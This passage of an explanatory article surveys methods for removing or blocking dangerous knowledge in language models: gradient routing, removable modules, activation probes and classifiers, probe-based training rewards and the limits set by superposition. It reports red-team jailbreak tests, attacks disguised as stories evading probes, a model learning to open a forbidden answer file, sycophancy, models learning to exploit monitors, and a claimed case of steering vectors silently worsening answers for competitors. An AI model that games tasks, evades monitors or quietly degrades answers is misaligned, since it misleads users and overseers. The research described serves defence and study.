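Absorption depends on the removable neurons being active on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, sends labelled text only through a removable MLP and all other text only through an ordinary one, so the ordinary MLP learns any unlabelled tree stories. In Cloud and colleagues' test, deleting the removable MLP removed what the network had learned from the tree stories only when every one of them was labelled.

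Absorption can also spread further than intended. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This spread helps if the labels cover only part of a dangerous subject, but it also means that the labels don't determine exactly what a deletion removes.

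### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic and its fellowship program, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. This protects the weights that feed a neuron but not its write vector, whose gradient depends on the activation and on the error in later layers and never passes through the block. SGTM blocks the gradients of the weights themselves, and it treats three groups of text differently:

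- On text labelled as belonging to the target subject, the whole network makes the prediction but only the removable weights learn.
- On text that is confidently harmless, the removable weights are zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all other text, training runs as usual.

In the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of them about biology. In each block, the removable part was 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. For each result, they calculated how much less computing an ordinary model would have needed to predict the same text equally well, so a higher figure means the model is worse at that subject.

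| Method | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they used the freed training steps to learn more of it. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was about 5% (the paper also gives 6%). It removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry, so on these numbers it looks like the better tradeoff. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be practical in this setting, but argue that large models learn so efficiently that a few missed articles could teach them a dangerous skill. The case for SGTM therefore depends mainly on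 how it handles wrong labels.

They measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, where they knew all the correct labels and could hide some of them. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have learned from all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The test is easy in one respect, because Spanish and English share few words, while a paper on vaccine design and one on making a virus more contagious share most of theirs.

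To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal states, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM and strict-filter models each needed 92 million, and the weak-filter model needed 85 million. The full dataset contains about 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model had to learn most of the subject again. Part of its resistance to relearning came from being a slightly worse model overall. When compared with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, it relearned about as slowly as the weak-filter model.

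### One module for each subject

Deleting the removable part gives a safe model, and keeping it should give a second model for vetted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory. With SGTM's default settings, this second model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing, because so few of its weights could learn the subject. Looser masking reduced this figure to 30%, and deleting the removable part still raised it to 88%.

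Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a method for this purpose, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. On virology text, for example, the main network and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from this text, and in the main experiment the main network learns from it half the time. On general text, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the main network learns to work with or without one.

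Researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for private software. Switching the model's modules on and off came close to matching five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the computing. The four modules can be switched in any combination, so one model has 16 possible versions.

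GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no label. After removal, the GRAM model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because general language skill is enough to predict much of a virology paper.

The team repeated the fully labelled experiment at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, although the team ran the two largest sizes only once each. Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed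 level of danger therefore can't rely only on the gap between it and an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues also note that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. It trains a model on filtered text, freezes it and then trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when labels were missing. This kind of separation doesn't have to reduce general ability much. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which separates knowledge by its source, reports an average of 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer of the same size.

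### What labels and deletions miss

All these methods require someone to name the harm before training and to recognize it in text. Classifiers can do this for biology, but they also flag much harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite one that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it as a filter would discard over 8% of the training data. In the tests of absorption, labels were mostly missing at random. A real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text, perhaps old scans or papers that never use the usual terms, and the removable neurons may have learned little that helps to predict those. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question. Text that teaches a model to deceive is even harder to label, since that could include most novels.

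Deleting knowledge also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models, like models trained on filtered data, to be vulnerable when a user puts the missing information into the prompt. A model that can search the web could find that information itself. If the dangerous skill consists largely of ordinary biology applied to a harmful end, the remaining network may still have most of the knowledge it requires. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing could reduce that harm. Most of these experiments measured how well a model predicted text, and none measured whether it could help someone make a weapon.

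### Adding removable experts to a finished model

Work on mixture-of-experts models weakens what was for years the most obvious objection to routing, that it has to start with an untrained network and so cannot be used on existing models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is divided into many smaller MLPs called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run.

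Since experts are separate parts, it is tempting to find the ones that handle hazardous text and switch them off. But ordinary training doesn't reliably give each expert its own subject. The experts that run most often on hazardous text tend to be general-purpose ones that run on everything, and even the more specific ones do other work. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, warn that setting these to zero would severely damage general ability. Their method, REX, adds new experts and moves the hazardous knowledge into them:

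1. For each expert, it subtracts how often the router picks it on general text from how often the router picks it on hazardous text. It copies the experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals.
2. It continues training. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. The router learns from both and gets a penalty for sending general text to the copies.
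3. It deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to what is left.

The last step is needed because the original experts and the attention layers still hold some of the knowledge. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then applied standard fine-tuning to the models, using 250 million tokens. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best competing method, close to the original model's 83.2%, and from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX.

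In the REX procedure, the developer reattaches the hazardous experts before fine-tuning so that they can absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, then deletes them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have these experts to reattach. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can finish training a model without restoring the knowledge, but weaker evidence that outsiders can't restore it.

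### Networks with few connections

Another approach trains the whole network so that people can find any function afterwards, without naming the harm in advance or choosing where each function goes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero, so a neuron could read from and write to only a few places. This discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

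They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. A program learned which units to keep and mean-ablated all the others.

One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry values between them) and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. If a filter held the second neuron at its average, the head would copy the same value in both cases, and the model's choice of closing mark would no longer depend on the opening mark.

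Keeping only such circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and ablating them while keeping everything else severely damaged it, so the rest of the network had no good substitute. But removing a circuit could affect other functions. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, of which the task uses nine, and only some nodes had the same meaning across all the training data.

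At the same pretraining loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary ones. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made circuits smaller but predictions worse, while widening the network and keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many weights in these models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models, but this doesn't reduce the computing required.

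Sparse models might still help with ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model, translated the change and added it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for ending a line with a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged model on one important subject, such as deception or refusal, which would avoid the work of explaining the entire model. A developer would again need examples of that subject, but could collect them after training the original model.

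## Reading internal signals and blocking the answer instead

A developer can also use internal signals without changing the network. A probe reads the activations during the forward pass, and if the probe's score is high, the system refuses the request, stops the answer or sends the conversation to a stronger check. Because the probe only reads the activations, the model runs as it did in testing, and no edit can push it into an untested state.

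Reading also requires less knowledge than editing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that finding information in a network doesn't settle what we can conclude from it. For example, a probe might recognize virology from activations that the model doesn't use when it writes its answer. Editing those activations wouldn't change the answer, but the probe could still work well as a trigger for blocking it.

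### Training a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies a token's activations x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the resulting score into a probability of harm:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b on labelled conversations until p is high for harmful ones and low for harmless ones. The labels usually apply to whole conversations, but a probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it needs a sensible score at every token. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards p = 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless.

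Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, solve this with two changes. They average the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one stray high score doesn't count as harm. They then weight each position's training error by e raised to its averaged score, divided by the sum of these values over the conversation. If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the error, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation dominates it. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

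Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Combining scores over a long text

A harmful request may take up 50 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt. If those tokens score 6 and the rest score −2, the prompt's average score is −1.996, and the probe misses the request. Taking the highest score would catch it, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one stray 6. A compromise is to average over windows of ten tokens and take the highest average. The harmful passage still scores 6, but a single stray 6 among scores of −2 gives only −1.2.

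In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared such rules for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained these probes only on short prompts, then tested them on a set that included long prompts built from whole code repositories. Their selected probe uses ten-token windows and learns how much weight to give each token. The "attention" probe learns similar weights but averages over the entire prompt. The last row is for a language model instructed to classify the prompt.

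| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear, running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
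| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also covers other test sets. It counts the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and Google wants to flag almost no ordinary users. False alarms on harmless security questions, which are easily confused with attacks, count for much less. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of the short harmless security questions.

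Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but was 22 times as expensive. A better rule for combining scores achieved nearly the same result without that cost.

### What Google and Anthropic run

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini for its users. They also tested a cascade, which uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide enough that the ranking is uncertain.

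Anthropic's system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every conversation. When that score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues compared the system with three earlier designs. They paid people to find a single strategy to get past each system on eight forbidden questions, and counted a strategy as a serious breach if it produced detailed answers to more than five.

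| System | Computing cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the clearest result. The robustness figure for the probe system comes from one breach in about 198,000 attempts. The same number of attempts would have produced three or four breaches at the oldest design's rate and one or two at the two middle designs' rate, so the data can't show that the probe made the system harder to break.

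The drop in refusals also needs careful interpretation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the oldest design, reported 0.38% more refusals and 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues contrast that 0.38% with their 0.05%, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073%. The probe system refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The probe system's figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic that normally doesn't affect what users receive.

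Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. But in Google's tests, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Google's probes read only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's also reads the answer, which may reveal a request that the prompt disguised.

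Both systems read activations and leave them unchanged. There is little evidence that any developer edits activations in a regular product. Golden Gate Claude used edited activations, but it was a one-day demonstration. A personal blog post, *Fable 5's Silent Sabotage* (2026), claims that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed the use of steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations. According to the post, they silently worsened answers for researchers building competing models, and Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. This second-hand account is weak evidence by itself, but it is reason enough not to assume that commercial systems never edit activations.

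### Most alarms can be false

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are right. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then

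share of alarms that are right = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Google's selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary, about 12% of its alarms would be actual attacks. The same arithmetic applies to every conditional filter, including the clamps and caps that act on features and directions, so the effect on harmless requests matters most.

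If the system refuses, 999 people get no answer, but they know they were refused and can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere. The developer can use the complaints to find out what the detector gets wrong.

With a second check, most people whose harmless requests set off the detector notice only a short delay. If the check confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, the system refuses about 94 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so about 90% of its refusals are right. This assumes that the check doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so a probe and a classifier make a good pair. In their trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated cases.

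If the filter silently changes the activations, 999 people get an answer from an altered network. A mild edit might leave most of these answers as good as before, which would be better than refusing. But if the edit makes the model worse at chemistry, a student could get a wrong explanation that looks like any other answer. The student would have no reason to complain, so the developer may never learn how often this happens. A silent edit therefore requires either a far more precise detector than a second check requires, or good evidence that the edit is harmless on ordinary requests.

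### What blocking cannot repair

Supporters of editing reply that blocking is all or nothing. If someone asks for an opinion on a business plan and the model flatters them, they need a franker answer rather than a refusal. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* describes experiments on open models in which researchers changed such traits by adding directions to the activations while the model kept answering. In a more serious example, the floor on the Assistant Axis led the model to give the distressed user a better answer, whereas a block would have left the user with none.

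If a system that only reads internal signals detects a problem, it could have the model write another answer, but a model that tends to flatter may well flatter again. Blocking seems better suited to requests where any useful answer is dangerous, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, while editing activations seems better suited to legitimate requests where only the manner of the answer is wrong.

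### Using a probe's score during training

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, uses probe scores to train unwanted behavior out of models, so that nothing has to be blocked or edited when the finished model runs. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to supply the reward in training that reduced hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire reports that the probe could still be used as a monitor afterwards.

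In November 2026 the company extended this to other behaviors. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target. A file contained the target itself, and the prompt told the model not to open it. For each attempt, the researchers took the highest projection M of the layer-19 activations onto a direction associated with cheating. They compared it with the other attempts in a group of 32 and subtracted the result from the ordinary reward r:

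r′ = r − λ (M − group average of M) / (group standard deviation of M)

With λ at its maximum of 0.4, an attempt two standard deviations above the average loses 0.8, while a correct first answer earns 1. Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them within ten updates. With the penalty, the model almost stopped opening it and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. On chess puzzles that had a similar forbidden file and were not part of the training, the ordinarily trained model opened the file 99% of the time, and the penalized models opened it at most 0.4% of the time.

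"Without opening the file" is a narrow definition of honesty, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could learn to give that number instead. A program can also detect an opened file without a probe. Discarding the attempts in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs, but the baselines did not include a direct penalty for opening it. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a similar problem, in which a nearly perfect probe added almost nothing to a simple check of the model's output. Probe rewards should be most useful for behavior that such checks can't detect.

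Sycophancy is a better example. When OLMo 3 7B was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it became more likely to abandon an answer when a user challenged it, although a judge model labeled fewer than 1% of the training answers sycophantic. Removing suspicious pairs hardly helped. Fel and colleagues instead penalized the model for relying on sycophancy when it favored one answer over the other. For a sycophancy direction v, the penalty is the square of the activations' projection onto v times the rate at which the model's preference changes along v. It is zero if the preference doesn't depend on v, even if the model still represents sycophancy. The penalty kept sycophancy near its level before this training, preserved the gains on general benchmarks, and worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

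The main objection is that training against a probe may teach the model to evade it. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", because optimizing against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. Fel and colleagues found that the damage depends heavily on how the probe's score enters training. If the program treats the score as a fixed reward, training mainly changes which answers the model writes. If gradients also flow through the score, training can lower it by moving the activations while the answer stays the same. On the number puzzles, this second method reduced the original probe's accuracy from 98% to 57%, while accuracy under the other variants was 87% to 90%. A newly trained linear probe recovered 97% to 98% accuracy in every case.

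They found the same pattern when they trained two models against harmful answers. A reward based on a frozen copy of each original model lowered the average harm score on a set of jailbreak requests from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to about 0.85. But Mistral-7B answered 80% of safe questions that resemble harmful ones, down from 98%. With longer training, answers turned into moralizing or repeated refusals, which also score as harmless. They ran each setting only once.

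A new linear probe may not always be enough. When Fel and colleagues located and removed the direction carrying an unwanted property in a small artificial network at least every ten steps, linear probes found almost nothing. The network still used the property, though, through a nonlinear code that only a more complex probe could read. Errors in the detector also do more harm during training. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalties reduced reward hacking more than screening out flagged attempts did, but with inaccurate monitors the penalties did more damage to programming ability, and some models learned to exploit the monitors' flaws.

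Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested its technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends such research but predicts that frontier developers will not be early adopters, because they would have to change highly optimized training systems.

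## Does a harmful function sit in a few units?

A probe can catch a dangerous request even if the signal it reads is spread over the whole network, but suppression also depends on what else the same neurons do. Zeroing 50 neurons would be enough if they held everything a model needs to explain nerve agents and did nothing else. If 50,000 neurons shared that work and also handled pesticides, solvents and laboratory safety, no choice of neurons would remove it without damaging those other abilities. The hope behind much of this research, as Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes it, is that developers who understood a model well enough could simply deactivate the parts responsible for cheating or deceiving, but this only works if such parts exist.

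### Three features in two neurons

The main theoretical reason for doubt is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example with three features in two dimensions, which we can treat as two neurons. Each feature, when active, adds its own direction to the pair of activations:

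w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures feature i by multiplying the activations h with wᵢ and replacing a negative result with zero:

rᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h)

If only one feature is active, the readings are exactly right. For example, with feature 2 alone, the product with w₂ is 1 and the products with w₁ and w₃ are −1/2, so the readings are 0, 1 and 0. The table shows how the readings (r₁, r₂, r₃) change when a filter zeroes one of the neurons.

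| Active feature | No filter | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

Zeroing neuron 1 erases feature 1 and weakens the other two by a quarter, which may be acceptable if feature 1 is the harmful one. But if feature 2 is harmful, neither neuron is a good target. Zeroing neuron 1 leaves three quarters of feature 2, while zeroing neuron 2 leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 identical, so later layers receive the same signal for a harmful input as for a harmless one.

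Removing the direction w₂ works better. It erases feature 2 completely, though it also weakens features 1 and 3 by a quarter. That loss comes from the overlap between the directions, and Shi and colleagues give a lower bound showing that three directions of equal length in a plane can't all overlap less than these do. Clamping a learned feature can avoid the loss. An encoder that uses the same reading rule returns zero for feature 2 when only feature 1 or 3 is active, so the filter subtracts nothing. But if all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero, as if none were active, so no filter that reads only these two neurons could detect the harmful feature.

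A network can benefit from sharing neurons between features that are rarely active at the same time. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of storing two on-off features in a single number. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store their difference, f₁ − f₂, and read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. Storing the difference fails only when both features are on. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 0.0002 for storing the difference and 0.01 for storing only one feature.

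Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition. Suppose a two-neuron layer stores two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so zeroing either neuron damages both features. But the directions are at right angles, so removing one leaves the other intact. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a good reason to try filtering directions, but it doesn't show whether those directions overlap.

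### A layer with known features

Superposition is hard to test in an ordinary language model because nobody has a list of the features it contains. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model whose neurons could serve as that list. It has five layers and writes children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations can be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialize. As a check, another language model described 100 neurons from the text that activated them most, then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

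The researchers then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse layers and examined how the new layer represented the original neurons. When an original neuron was active, about 20 of the new neurons accounted for 80% of the new layer's average response. Each new neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original ones. One new neuron combined four original neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

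These numbers suggest that filtering single neurons would affect many other functions. Suppressing one of the original functions in the new layer means acting on about 20 neurons, each serving about 150 functions. That could disturb up to 3,000 of the 8,192 functions, though the real number would probably be lower because functions that often occur together tended to share neurons.

The experiment shows that superposition appears when a layer has too few neurons for its work. It doesn't show that commercial language models have too few neurons, since Korznikov and colleagues forced the compression and trained the smaller layer only to copy the larger one. According to a formula they fitted to 35 small models, making activity sparser by reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well.

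### The cat-and-car neuron

In 2020, researchers were trying to reverse-engineer the image classifier InceptionV1. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), neurons that respond to unrelated things were a major obstacle, and the researchers suspected that superposition was the cause. One well-known neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of those researchers and now at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argues that he and others had misread this evidence. He looked at the neuron again and concluded that it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

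Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise in a similar way, when a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training. He calls this recursive generalization. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of his examples on the blog thezvi. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to words with "pr", to some Bengali text and to apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

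He also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole appears to be one end of a neuron's range. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that rounded shapes push the V-shape neuron the other way, and in a gated layer the activation can be negative. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's write vector instead of adding it, so the two ends can have different effects.

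Distinguishing a neuron's positive and negative activations matters for filtering because they can serve different functions. Zeroing the neuron would remove both functions, while zeroing only its positive activations would suppress one and leave the other.

The size of the advance is disputed. In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. But Mowshowitz warns against comparing the old 1.7% directly with the new 90% for Qwen, and the results clearly depend on the criterion used. Earlier research described in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* used no new theory of what neurons do, yet it found that people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 35% of ordinary MLP neurons, about twenty times the 1.7%.

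Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. The history of the "iy" neuron explains how "do it yourself" came to share it with "iy", but someone could reasonably count those as two meanings. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The audit's details might settle some of this, but the technical companion paper that should contain them had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay.

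### One neuron per meaning is not one neuron per harm

The audit didn't measure the side effects of removing a neuron, which matter a lot for a filter. Suppose a developer wants an image classifier to stop recognizing cats. Zeroing the V-shape neuron will also affect cars, foxes and pool tables, whether we describe the neuron as responding to a mixture of unrelated things or as detecting one shape. The second description makes these side effects easier to predict but doesn't reduce them.

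Narrow neurons also make it less likely that a broad harm has its own neuron. Cammarata thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons, and he describes one that responds to a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. If neurons are that specific, instructions for making a nerve agent may involve hundreds of them, such as neurons for phosphorus compounds, reaction temperatures, glassware and numbered steps. Each would have one clear meaning, and almost none would be harmful. Nanda makes the same point in an example reported by Hindustan Times, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

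A model might have a later neuron that responds to the dangerous combination itself, which would be a good target. But the model doesn't need one to write the instructions. It only has to predict each next word well, and ordinary chemistry neurons may be enough for that.

Cammarata expects deception to have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by looking, and thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than pulling one vague concept out of it. If he is right, a developer could at least list the narrow neurons that contribute to a harm and see which harmless tasks share them. The grammar and geography circuits that Arora and colleagues found suggest that such a list can be short, at least for simple tasks.

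### Selective neurons and important neurons

Cammarata's audit is mostly about what activates a neuron. Experiments that change the network address a filter's needs more directly. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues asked whether neurons with an obvious preference are especially important to a classifier. They measured each neuron's preference as

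selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on its favorite class of image and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. When the researchers ablated neurons, the selective ones proved no more important to the network's performance than the others. A neuron that responds mainly to insults might likewise contribute little to writing them.

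This result is limited by its main measure, which was performance on all classes together. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every example of one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A filter is meant to remove one ability and leave the rest, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect its effect.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps us choose where to change it. They located facts by causal tracing. This method corrupts the subject of a prompt, such as "the Eiffel Tower" in a question about its city, then restores the original internal state at one place and measures how much of the correct answer returns. They also edited the weights of different MLP layers to change the same facts. The tracing results barely predicted which layer was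 best to edit, even when the goal was to erase the fact.

One possible explanation is that information passes through many layers before the answer, so an edit can intercept it far from where tracing shows the strongest effect. This partly helps filtering, because a developer may be able to suppress a function without knowing exactly where it is. But it also means that even a convincing map of a function can't replace testing the filter.

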